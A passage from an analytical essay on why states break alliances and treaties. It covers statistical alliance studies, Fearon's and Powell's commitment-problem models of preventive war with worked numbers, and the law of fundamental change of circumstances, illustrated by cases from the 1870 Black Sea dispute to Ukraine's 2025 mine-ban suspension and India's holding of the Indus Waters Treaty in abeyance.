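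The capability share is a poor guide to this. Long cites Stephen Biddle's calculation that such measures predict the winner of a war only slightly better than tossing a coin. Long therefore counted how many earlier wars the ally had won and added that number to Leeds's model. He dropped 17 decisions in which the ally had no record of fighting.

States were less likely to abandon an ally with more past victories, a statistically significant result (p = 0.020) that held when the 17 excluded decisions were put back in (p = 0.033). But the effect disappeared when the ally's record was measured by subtracting defeats from victories or by comparing the casualties on each side. A count of victories also favours states that fight often, since a country with ten wins and ten defeats scores higher than one with three wins and no defeats. The count may therefore partly measure how active a power the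 ally was rather than how well it fought.

Long's results for the other variables are more useful here. A shift in the potential violator's own power had the largest effect on the predicted probability of violation, followed by a change in its political institutions. The ally's record of victories had a smaller effect than either. If Leeds's result had only reflected some allies' bad military prospects, adding a measure of those prospects should have reduced it. Long's count of victories is a crude measure, so this is a weak test. He also used the same 143 cases, so he was rechecking her evidence rather than adding independent evidence.

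Long's argument is also closer to the changed-conditions view than it first appears. He asks why anyone would ally with a proven loser, and answers that military effectiveness can decline after the signing. That decline is also a change in conditions, though the capability share may not reflect it.

A state that has joined the war can still escape later by making a separate peace. Alex Weisiger, who studies wartime coalitions, finds that battlefield circumstances drive these exits. A front can collapse within weeks, but the capability share has only one value a year, so a study that relied on the share alone could miss what made a government leave. The causes can also be hard to separate, as in Russia's exit from the First World War. Russia had promised Britain and France in 1914 not to make a separate peace, but by the time it signed one with Germany in March 1918, its army had disintegrated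 and two revolutions had replaced its government.

### What would separate the two explanations

Suppose two states' allies call for help in the same year. Both states have the same odds of winning and would lose equally little by staying out, but only one has gained or lost much power since it signed. That state is more likely to break its promise if changed conditions break treaties, whereas the two should be equally reliable if violations depend only on who is tested and who can escape.

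Long comes closest to this comparison. War had triggered the obligations of every state in his sample, so each had an opportunity to renege. His model also includes the ally's military record and whether the ally was the original target, and the power shift still matters most. The model omits the enemy's strength, who else was likely to join, and how dangerous the region was, and the sample covers only crises that became wars. Nieman and Gibler address regional danger and Weisiger addresses battlefield conditions, but none of these studies combines all these conditions with power shifts in one model.

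A study that held the odds of winning constant would still need careful reading, because a state's power affects those odds. A government that has grown weaker may break its promise precisely because it now expects to lose. Holding the odds constant removes that part of the effect, so a smaller estimate would not show that power shifts matter little. A better test would look for cases where the odds changed for an unrelated reason, such as an enemy gaining a new partner shortly before the war, and check whether allies whose own power had shifted were still more likely to stay out.

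## The case that a foreseen power shift defeats the agreement in advance

The alliance studies cover only treaties that governments signed, but a foreseen power shift can also prevent a treaty from being signed. If two governments both foresee that one will soon be much stronger, the other may refuse any long-term deal because it expects the stronger side to rewrite the terms. This argument belongs to the bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that, in the field's widely used textbooks, this theory has displaced the older picture in which states simply seek victory.

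### Why some deal always beats fighting

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth, so the two sides have less to share afterwards. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, A would win a war 60% of the time, and the war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 0.54 to A on average (0.6 × 0.9) and 0.36 to B (0.4 × 0.9). Any division that gives A between 54% and 64% of the territory leaves both better off than a war would. Even if A holds only 30% today and is ready to fight for more, B would do better to hand over another 24% of the territory than to go to war.

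Fearon's first explanation for why states fight is secrecy. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reason to bluff. His second is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later have reason to break it. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements the way a court enforces a contract between citizens.

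Fearon also considered whether wars happen because some things, such as a throne, can't be divided, and found that explanation less convincing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. The rivals could draw lots for the throne, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the expense of fighting, but it is hard to get the loser to accept the result.

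### The promise a rising state cannot make

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects a rival to grow stronger. Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can demand more, whereas scholars had usually assumed that it fears a later attack.

The rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it would like to reassure its rival. It could promise to keep to today's terms for good, but nobody can enforce that promise. Once the state is stronger, it will gain by asking for more, and its rival, whose prospects in a war have worsened, will give way. Both governments can foresee this. In Fearon's model, the promise therefore fails even though they know each other's aims perfectly and neither wants war for its own sake.

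Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Austrian and German leaders expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, which could break up Austria-Hungary from within. In principle, Russia could have promised to hold back there in return for not being attacked. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks the fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war. He doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

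### The largest shift that peace can bear

A small model shows how large a power shift must be to rule out peace. Two states dispute a prize that yields 1 unit of benefit per period, and whoever wins a war keeps it for ever. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the declining state's chance of winning a war now.
- *d* is the drop in that chance. From the next period on, it is *p* − *d*.
- *f* is the discount factor, the value today of one unit next period. If *f* is 0.9, one unit in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − *f*), or 10 units, today.
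- *c* is the declining state's one-off cost of fighting.

The derivation compares fighting now with the best peace on offer.

1. Fighting now is worth *p*/(1 − *f*) − *c* to the declining state.
2. After the shift, fighting would be worth (*p* − *d*)/(1 − *f*) − *c*. The rising state then concedes exactly this much, because its rival will accept anything at least as good as war.
3. Before the shift, the most the rising state can hand over is the whole prize for one period, worth 1. The best peaceful offer is therefore 1 + *f* × [(*p* − *d*)/(1 − *f*) − *c*].
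4. Peace holds only if the offer in step 3 is at least as large as the value of fighting in step 1. Rearranging gives:

1 − *p* + *c*(1 − *f*) ≥ *f d*/(1 − *f*)

The right-hand side is what the declining state loses through the shift, valued today. The term 1 − *p* on the left is the most the rising state can give its rival in the first period beyond the share that matches the rival's present strength. The cost of war adds little to the left-hand side. The declining state saves *c* by not fighting today, but the rising state can later offer it that much less because fighting would still be costly, so only the difference, *c*(1 − *f*), helps to keep the peace.

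If *p* = 0.6, *f* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 and the right-hand side is 9*d*, so peace is possible only if the shift is at most 5 percentage points. If the declining state's chance of winning will instead fall by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, fighting now is worth 5.5 units to it and the best peaceful offer is worth 3.25. It therefore attacks, even though war leaves less for the two states to share.

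Fearon states the condition using the rising state's chances of winning, *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. War follows if *f p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *f*)². Substituting 1 − *p* for *p*₁ and 1 − *p* + *d* for *p*₂ gives the condition above with the sign reversed.

Powell's condition is more general. Let M₁ be what the rising state could secure by fighting, M₂ what the declining state could secure, and B the value of the whole prize over time. Agreement breaks down if

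*f* × M₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

If the rising state's power will grow by more than the two states save by not fighting, it cannot credibly promise the other state enough to prevent a war.

This bound is looser than the small model's because Powell calculates it from the most that the rising state could credibly concede. After the shift, the rising state will insist on what it could get by fighting, but it could let its rival have everything beyond that, including all that both states gain by avoiding war. If each state would lose 0.5 units by fighting, the figures compare as follows.

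| Drop in the declining state's chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful offer if the rising state keeps the later savings | Best peaceful offer if the declining state keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 15 points | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 30 points | 5.5 | 3.25 | 4.15 |

If the shift is between 5 and 15 points, peace depends on which state can dictate terms afterward. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) prove in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, that no bargaining procedure can secure lasting peace when the shift exceeds 15 points. With a 30-point shift, the declining state would fight even if it could count on the more generous terms.

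### What makes a larger shift bearable

The speed of a power shift matters more than its total size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by 5 points a period for six periods, instead of 30 points at once. The rising state can keep the peace by conceding the whole prize in the first period, 95% of it in the second, 90% in the third, and so on down to 75% in the sixth. After that, the declining state gets 25% for good. These concessions are worth 5.5 units today to the declining state, the same as fighting. The rising state keeps conceding because its rival could still fight at each stage, so the declining state doesn't have to rely on a distant promise.

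A more destructive war also makes larger shifts bearable, though how much larger depends on which state keeps the savings from avoiding it. If the rising state keeps them, increasing the declining state's losses from war from 0.5 to 5 units, half the value of the entire prize, only raises the largest bearable shift from 5 points to 10. If the declining state keeps them, losses of a little over 1.2 units on each side are enough to make the 30-point shift bearable.

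Greater patience, by contrast, lowers the limit on the shift. If *f* is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the strict version of the model allows a shift of only 0.4 points. This is partly because war has a one-off cost in that version, which becomes trivial next to a prize that lasts for ever. Powell prefers to assume that war destroys a fixed share of the prize. Very patient states then fight only if the shift exceeds the share destroyed divided by the share that survives. If war destroys a tenth, the limit is about 11 points.

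The rising state could also make up the shortfall with an advance payment it can't take back, if it had the means. In the 30-point example, the offer falls short by 2.25 units. Paying this would leave the rising state with 4.5 units, compared with 3.5 from fighting now, so it would gain from the deal. But it has already offered the whole of the current prize, and most of its wealth lies in the future. Baliga and Sjöström point out that borrowing from a third party doesn't solve this, because the lender couldn't make the state repay.

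Another solution is to bargain over power itself. If the rising state could reliably give up 25 of its 30 points, the remaining 5 would be bearable. Fearon sees the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" as this kind of bargain, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, goes further and asks why a rising state wouldn't limit its future strength before it alarms anyone, as states do when they accept demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. In his model, states that can negotiate over what determines their power never fight because of a shift in it.

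How much power a state can give up in practice depends on the source of that power. A government can dismantle missiles but can hardly hand over a growing population. Even after disarming, a state that keeps its factories and engineers can break its promise and rearm.

Some concessions make the problem worse because they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because its leaders believed he would use the gains to press for more, and the two countries fought the Winter War. Baliga and Sjöström call this situation Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. They add that in a civil war, the settlement itself can cause the power shift, because it usually requires the rebels to disarm.

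Even these disputes need not end in war. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, the states never fight if each small piece of territory changes the balance only slightly. One side keeps giving up territory because each further concession leaves it no worse off than a war would. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in the other side's strength. Powell adds that in some versions of the model a small jump isn't enough. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the jump may have to be at least 11 points.

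### Why states seldom fight preventive wars

Power shifts all the time, and governments rarely start wars to stop it. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had built a large nuclear force, Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He feared that the expense of deterring the Soviets indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a different problem, the burden of permanent armament, but the United States also saw a dangerous shift coming and did not start a war to prevent it.

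How rare preventive wars are depends on what counts as one. The historian A.J.P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy argued that the preventive motive rarely causes a war by itself. Fearon cites both and is closer to Levy, since he expects fear of decline to combine with other causes, such as secrecy about military strength.

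The best reply to the objection is that the model predicts few such wars. Rivals can usually tolerate a rise spread over decades, and *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs, argues that economic growth rarely produces a shift that is both large and rapid. Most such shifts come from deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment, they would attack before it made the state stronger, so a government that understands this doesn't invest. Preventive war then requires uncertainty about whether a state is arming. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a state that gave up an arms programme for fear of attack looks much the same in the data as one that never wanted the weapons.

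Erik Gartzke raised a broader objection in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon had already conceded part of this, since the lack of a world authority is constant and can't explain why one pair of states fights and another doesn't. He answered that the models identify factors that do vary, such as the size of the shift compared with the losses war would bring. Those factors support predictions about which disputes are riskier, but not about which will end in war.

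Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one of the states. The small model doesn't address this objection because it assumes that the winner keeps the prize forever. In practice, losers often recover and reopen the dispute. If the declining state expects that, fighting is worth less to it than 5.5 units, and peace can survive a larger shift in power. A war could still be worthwhile if it removed the source of the rival's growth, for example by taking an industrial region.

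### The treaties that nobody signs

Fearon's and Powell's models concern rivals dividing a prize, whereas allies want to cooperate and would usually manage alone if they failed to agree. The reasoning still applies to alliances in which one member contributes early and benefits later. Suppose a small state offers a growing neighbour military bases now in return for twenty years of protection. If both expect the neighbour to need the bases for only five years, the small state has little reason to expect protection for the other fifteen. It may refuse, or ask for a five-year treaty. But if an alliance benefits both members every year, they can sign it and let it lapse when the balance of power changes. Foreseeable power shifts should therefore be a greater obstacle to settlements between enemies than to alliances.

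When a government refuses to sign because it foresees a power shift, the agreement never appears in the treaty data. Suppose 100 pairs of governments would gain from a pact, and 20 of them foresee a large shift and never sign. Of the 80 pairs that sign, 30 go through a shift that nobody foresaw, and 12 of their pacts break. Of the other 50 pacts, 5 break. A study of the signed treaties would find that 40% break after a power shift and 10% break without one. If the 20 unsigned pacts are included, 32 of the 50 pairs with a power shift, or 64%, end up without a working agreement.

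Leeds and Savun's 10% threshold for a power shift is also low by the standards of these models. Suppose two allies each hold 5% of world capability, and one rises to 5.5% while the other stays the same. The rising ally's share of their combined capability goes from 50% to 52.4%. If we crudely assume that its chance of winning a war against the other equals that share, the chance rises by 2.4 percentage points, less than half the largest shift compatible with peace in the strict version of the model. Their category also includes much larger shifts, but the theory implies that the large ones in the sample were mostly slow or unexpected.

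The finding that a power shift raises the yearly risk of violation by about 154% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if both parties knew that one was about to become far stronger, and for such cases it could be too high or too low. The parties might never agree. If they did, they would probably have found some safeguard, and their treaty might be less likely to be violated than the average one in the sample.

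Researchers could look for the missing agreements by collecting governments' forecasts of each other's growth and checking whether pairs of states that expected their relative power to shift signed fewer treaties, or shorter-term ones. Archives would help with negotiations that failed, but less with deals that nobody thought worth proposing, such as the Russian promise over the Balkans.

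## What the law allows when circumstances change

Governments that want to leave a treaty early often argue that conditions have changed so much since the signing that the treaty no longer binds them. They seldom admit to breaking it. Lawyers call the doctrine behind this argument *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing thus". It conflicts with the basic rule of treaty law, *pacta sunt servanda*, or "agreements must be kept".

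Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, allowed a state to leave a treaty only when keeping it would ruin the state. *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?* (Kulaga, 2019) describes how jurists around 1900 turned this into a theory of vital interests. In their view, a state could leave a treaty that threatened its self-preservation or "vital development". In practice, this test was less strict than it sounds, because each government judged for itself when its vital interests were at stake.

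### The Black Sea case

The Treaty of Paris ended the Crimean War in 1856, after Britain, France, the Ottoman Empire and Sardinia had defeated Russia. It closed the Black Sea to warships and barred Russia and the Ottomans from keeping naval arsenals on its coast. A side agreement let each of them keep a few small patrol vessels there, and the treaty barred any change to that agreement without the other signatories' consent.

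Russia's foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, renounced the limits in a circular dated 31 October 1870. He argued that other states had already departed from the 1856 settlement, and that ironclad warships, which nobody had foreseen in 1856, made an undefended coast more dangerous. The timing suggests that France's weakness was another reason. France was one of the two powers most likely to enforce the limits, but it was losing a war with Prussia, and a large French army had surrendered at Metz four days earlier.

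The British government objected mainly to Russia's method. At a conference in London in January 1871, the powers declared that no state can free itself from a treaty, or change its terms, without the consent of the other parties. Russia signed the declaration. In March, the powers agreed to a new treaty that abolished the naval limits.

Russia therefore got what it wanted, although the other powers secured a statement that it had acted in the wrong way. In the terms Leeds and Savun use for alliances, the conference turned an abrogation into a renegotiation after the fact. The declaration had some value for the other governments, because Russia had conceded that its circular alone had not changed the law. But it hardly showed that a state would lose anything by acting first and asking for consent later.

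### The conditions in Article 62

The modern rule is Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which uses the phrase "fundamental change of circumstances" and avoids the Latin name. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted it in the 1960s. Schwelb (1969) reports in *Fundamental Change of Circumstances* that the Commission's Brazilian member, Gilberto Amado, recalled that jurists of his generation distrusted "that serpent of the law".

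The drafters distrusted the doctrine, so they worded Article 62 negatively, saying that a state may not invoke a fundamental change of circumstances unless certain conditions are met. Venezuela proposed wording that said when a state may invoke one, but withdrew it after other delegations protested that it would turn the exception into the rule. Western and socialist governments shared this concern. The delegate of Soviet Ukraine wanted states to use the doctrine only in very exceptional cases.

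A state that invokes Article 62 has to show that:

- the circumstances existed when the parties concluded the treaty;
- they have since changed fundamentally;
- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent;
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain.

The rule on foresight became stricter during drafting. The commission's 1963 version excluded a foreseen change only if the treaty also provided for its consequences. The final text excludes any change the parties foresaw. If both governments expected a power shift when they signed, neither can use it to leave the treaty under Article 62, however large it turns out to be.

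Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that a change is excluded only if the parties actually foresaw it, not if they merely could have, and that this requires proof. This reading follows the text closely. If every foreseeable change were excluded, hardly any war, revolution or economic crisis could qualify.

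The condition about consent refers to "the parties", so one government's private reason for signing is not enough. Kulaga points out that this condition fits awkwardly with the one on foresight. The circumstances must have been so important that their link to the treaty's purpose is plain, but the parties must not have described that link in a way that shows they expected a change. Few cases are likely to meet both conditions.

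The last condition is that the change must radically transform what the state still has to do under the treaty. Suppose a government has promised to sell a neighbour electricity at a fixed price for 30 years, and the market price then doubles. The bargain is now worse for the seller, but its obligation has not changed. A change that made the seller build a new power station to meet its commitment would come closer to a radical transformation.

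Even if a change meets every condition, a state can't use Article 62 to end a treaty that establishes a boundary. It also can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty, or of any other international obligation it owed to another party. For example, a state that became stronger by illegally seizing a treaty partner's territory could not cite its new strength as a reason to leave the treaty.

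Article 65 adds a procedure:

1. The state notifies the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why.
2. It gives them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency.
3. If nobody objects, it can go ahead.
4. If any party objects, they must look for a solution by negotiation, arbitration or other peaceful means.

If the parties to a dispute over changed circumstances find no solution within twelve months, any of them can start a conciliation procedure under Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, but the conciliators' report is not binding. The Convention therefore does not guarantee that a judge will decide every such dispute. The International Law Commission's commentary linked the resulting risk to treaties with the lack of courts that have compulsory jurisdiction.

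### What the courts have held

The convention took effect on 27 January 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties. But courts have applied much of Article 62 to older treaties as customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

The first major test was *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, which Britain brought against Iceland before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. In a 1961 exchange of notes, Britain had accepted a 12-mile Icelandic fishing zone, and the two governments had agreed that either could ask the court to settle a dispute over any further extension. Iceland then announced a 50-mile zone. It refused to appear in court, but argued in letters that changes in fishing had made the 1961 agreement obsolete.

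In 1973, the court ruled that it could hear the case. It was willing to consider that new fishing techniques might threaten Iceland's vital interests. Kulaga quotes the court's description of the "traditional view" that a change is fundamental if it endangers a state's existence or vital development. But the only obligation at issue was the promise to let the court decide. The court held that a change must make performance essentially different from what the state originally undertook. The two governments had agreed to submit this kind of dispute over a wider zone, so that obligation had not changed.

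Iceland lost the legal argument, but it extended its zone again, to 200 miles, and in 1976 Britain accepted tight limits on its trawlers there. Iceland had no navy, but its coastguard cut British nets, and it hosted a base that NATO badly wanted to keep.

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* concerned a 1977 treaty under which Hungary and Czechoslovakia were to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty over in 1992. It cited the fall of communism, the project's declining profitability, and new environmental knowledge and law. In 1997 the ICJ rejected all of these grounds:

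- The political changes were real, but not so closely linked to the treaty's purpose that the old political system had been an essential basis of consent.
- The project might have become less profitable, but not enough to transform the parties' obligations.
- The new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and some articles of the treaty allowed the parties to take it into account.

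The court added that the stability of treaties requires reserving the doctrine for exceptional cases. It also found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by putting its own diversion of the river into operation, and told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty, to negotiate. The treaty remained in force, but the joint project was not built. Binder notes in *Change and the Law of Treaties* that more than 25 years after the ruling, the two countries had not agreed and the case was still pending.

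The Court of Justice of the European Communities, now the EU's highest court, was more lenient in *Racke* (1998). In 1991, after war broke out in Yugoslavia, the Community suspended a trade agreement that gave Yugoslav goods lower customs duties. Racke, a German wine importer, had to pay the higher rate and argued that the suspension violated international law.

The judges asked only whether the Community's governments had made a manifest error in applying the doctrine, and found that they had not. Peace in Yugoslavia and institutions able to carry out the agreement had been essential conditions of the cooperation. The judges also held that customary law did not include the detailed procedure in Article 65.

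*Racke* is the best precedent for a government that wants to rely on changed circumstances, but it is weak. Kolb writes that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change since the Vienna Convention took effect. *Racke* is consistent with that only because the judges were leniently reviewing a decision by the Community's own institutions. They were also generous about the effect of the change. The Community could still easily have charged the lower duties, but the war had left little point in promoting trade with a country that was breaking up.

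### Why a gain in power rarely qualifies

Suppose an ally's capability share has risen from 5% to 8% since it signed a defence pact. If neither government treated the ally's weakness as the basis of the pact, the old balance of power wasn't essential to their consent. The ally's obligations haven't changed either. It must still fight if someone attacks its partner, and it can now do so more easily. Leeds and Savun expect it to leave because the alliance may be worth much less to it than before, but that loss of value doesn't meet Article 62's test, which concerns the extent of its obligations.

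A state that has lost power has a slightly better argument. If it promised to send 200,000 troops and now has only 150,000, it would fall short even if it sent its entire army. Under the test from *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, it could argue that its task is now essentially different from the one it agreed to. It would still have to show that its former strength was an essential basis of the pact and that nobody had foreseen its decline.

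Governments have still tried to use their own growing power as a reason to end treaty commitments. When France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command in 1966, Charles de Gaulle wrote to US President Lyndon Johnson that conditions had changed since 1949. His list of changes, which Kulaga quotes, included the evolution of France's "own situation and her own forces". France had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960. It announced it would end five bilateral agreements with the United States on bases, communications and a pipeline, but stayed in the alliance.

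The drafters gave alliances special thought when they discussed changes of policy. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the commission's early drafts, wanted to state that a government could never use a change in its own policies as grounds for leaving a treaty. Some colleagues thought this went too far, because an ally's political alignment might shift so radically that neither side wanted to continue the alliance. The commission dropped Waldock's paragraph, but Kulaga concludes that such a shift would count as grounds only if every party accepted it. A new government, or even a new system of government, normally inherits its predecessor's treaties.

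So the law gives little weight to the two changes that best predict broken alliances in the statistics. The two are compatible because Article 62 is about when a state is justified in leaving a treaty, and the alliance studies are about when states leave. Leeds linked power shifts to broken wartime promises, but she did not suggest that those states had a right to break them. When power shifts, a strict Article 62 makes it harder for a state that leaves a treaty to claim that it acted lawfully, but it doesn't make the treaty any safer.

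It is also impossible to tell from the statistics how often the legal excuse was valid. Leeds and Savun's coding rules appear to count ending an alliance early as a violation or abrogation even if a court would have accepted the state's reasons. Lawyers would have to review the cases one by one to find out how many could have satisfied Article 62. Judging by the court record, the number is probably small.

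### Ukraine and the mine ban

In July 2025, Ukraine suspended its participation in the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines. Its one-sentence notice, which the UN circulated as *Ukraine* (2025), invokes the Vienna Convention but names no article and gives no reasons. The UN received the notice on 18 July, and in it Ukraine declared the suspension effective from 17 July.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), the government argued in its bill to parliament that Ukraine had joined the convention relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. The government said Ukraine therefore could not have foreseen Russia's invasion, which removed an essential basis of its consent. An explanatory note to the bill gives another ground, Russian leaders' alleged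 intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. Two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, discuss this ground in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), which they wrote in a personal capacity.

The convention has an exit clause, which Poland, Finland and the Baltic states used in 2025. But a state that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over, so only suspension offered Ukraine any hope of release during the war. Zavorotko and Plotnikov stress a different reason for choosing suspension, that Ukraine intends to return to the convention once the threat has passed. Both reasons could have mattered.

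Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against mines, makes three main objections. States that join the mine-ban convention promise not to use mines "under any circumstances". Ukraine could have foreseen that it would fight some war, even if not this one. And Ukraine can't rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, because under Article 73 that convention does not settle what happens to treaties when hostilities break out between states.

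The objection based on the words "under any circumstances" is the most convincing. A ban that lapsed when a member faced invasion would offer little protection in the situations where armies are most likely to use mines. The argument about foresight is weaker if Kolb is right that the parties must actually have foreseen the change. Article 73 is less decisive than Human Rights Watch suggests, because the Vienna Convention leaves the question open rather than settling it against Ukraine. The answer would then depend on customary law.

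Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lose the right to invoke changed circumstances if it knows about the change but acts as though the treaty still applies. This rule causes Ukraine some difficulty because it reduced its mine stockpile after Russia first attacked it in 2014. Zavorotko and Plotnikov report a fall from 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020. Ukraine can answer that it protested to the UN in 2016 and 2018, and that the full-scale invasion of 2022 was a far greater change than the earlier fighting.

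Kolb thinks a claim under Article 62 is arguable but quite uncertain. He is more certain that, procedurally, Ukraine could not suspend the convention immediately by its own decision. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October 2025, about three months after the notice, and Norway and Colombia followed. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, argues that under Article 65 these objections should halt the suspension. It also quotes a letter from the UN's disarmament chief, who left it to the parties to settle any dispute.

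At their December meeting in Geneva, the parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention affirmed in their *Final report* (2025) that the convention does not allow suspension, and they called on Ukraine "as a State Party" to engage further. Zavorotko and Plotnikov had argued beforehand that such a meeting has no power to judge violations. They were right that it isn't a court, but the parties' collective reading of their own treaty carries some legal weight.

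Ukraine wanted to leave the convention because of a growing threat from Russia, which never joined it. Unlike the usual case of a rising state escaping its commitments, Ukraine had gained no power over the other members. The threat from Russia could grow without any change in the balance of power among the members, so a study that compared only their power would miss Ukraine's reason for wanting to leave.

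### India and the Indus waters

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. India has the use of the three eastern rivers, and Pakistan receives most of the water from the three western ones. The western rivers flow through Indian-controlled territory first, but India may use them only for limited purposes, including certain hydroelectric plants. The treaty has no clause that lets one side withdraw, and it remains in force until the two governments ratify another treaty to end it.

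On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, the Indian government announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism.

India's water secretary set out the grounds in a letter to her Pakistani counterpart on 24 April. She cited fundamental changes since 1960, including population growth and the need for clean energy. She also cited terrorism and Pakistan's refusal of India's 2023 and 2024 requests to renegotiate the treaty. Kulaga notes that in 2016 a spokesperson for the Indian National Congress, then in opposition, had already raised the possibility of using this argument against the treaty under Article 62.

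India is not a party to the Vienna Convention and Pakistan never ratified it, so customary law applies. Population growth is hard to call unforeseen, because two developing countries signed the treaty to share water indefinitely. The need for clean energy is easier to call unforeseen, since few governments worried about the climate in 1960. But that need makes the treaty's limits on Indian dams more burdensome without changing what the limits require, and the ICJ rejected a similar argument from Hungary about profitability.

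Terrorism is a more serious grievance, but it is not obviously a change in the circumstances on which the two governments based their division of the rivers. India's demand that Pakistan change its behaviour looks more like a countermeasure, a temporary breach meant to press another state to stop acting unlawfully. International law allows countermeasures under separate conditions, and India would have to show that Pakistan was responsible for the attacks and that its own response was proportionate.

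Pakistan replied on 24 April that the treaty did not allow unilateral suspension, and that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. A court of arbitration was already hearing a case Pakistan had brought under the treaty about the design of Indian dams. On 27 June 2025, the court ruled that India's announcement did not affect its power to hear the case, and noted that the treaty has no provision for unilateral abeyance or suspension. In a further award on 8 August, the court narrowly interpreted India's rights to build on the western rivers.

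India rejected both rulings. It has never accepted that the court was lawfully set up, and it said in June that it had no duty to perform the treaty while the treaty was in abeyance. The arbitrators' ruling on their own powers also left open some arguments India might make under general international law. Pakistan has a stronger legal position on the treaty's text, but India controls the upstream works.

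### Safety valve or pretext

The International Law Commission defended the doctrine on the grounds that a state might openly break a treaty that had come to place an undue burden on it if the law offered no way out. In the best examples, the other side agreed that the treaty had ended. After German unification, the Philippines accepted that the disappearance of East Germany was a fundamental change that terminated the trade agreement between them. In 2001, Poland invoked its new constitution to end several old cultural treaties with communist governments. According to Kulaga, Cambodia and Mongolia accepted the claim.

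These cases show that the doctrine can be useful, but little was at stake in them, and states that agree to end a treaty can do so without it. The commission's argument depends on harder cases, in which one side suffers badly and the other refuses to release it from the treaty. Courts have allowed very little use of the doctrine in those cases.

Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer, saw the doctrine of changed circumstances mostly as a pretext. In 1933 he wrote that states had rarely broken treaties in its name, and that when they had, self-preservation was plainly not at stake. The only exception would be if self-preservation covered every "change in the constellation of power" that let a state ignore a burdensome promise with impunity. That describes Russia in 1870 quite well. Its obligations had changed little since 1856, but other states had become less likely to enforce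 them.

The pretext view is too narrow, though, if it covers only strong states. Iceland, Hungary, Poland and Ukraine have all invoked changed circumstances, and none was a great power. Like Russia, each made the first judgement of its own case, usually with no court able to stop it in time. A weak state can also exploit this if its partners need its cooperation, as Iceland did.

Kulaga worries that governments are returning to the theory of vital interests. In 2016, Russia cited NATO's expansion and American sanctions when it suspended a plutonium disposal agreement with the United States. In 2019, Britain's attorney general told parliament that a state may withdraw from a treaty that no longer suits its "fundamental interests". If each government decides what its fundamental interests are, the conditions in Article 62 no longer restrain anyone.

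When a treaty has a withdrawal clause, governments often prefer to use it rather than argue that changed circumstances release them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001 under a clause that let either side withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Ecuador's constitutional court called the country's new constitution a fundamental change that justified ending an investment treaty with Chile, but the president relied on the treaty's withdrawal clause when he ended it in 2017.

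## Whose power must change, and relative to whom

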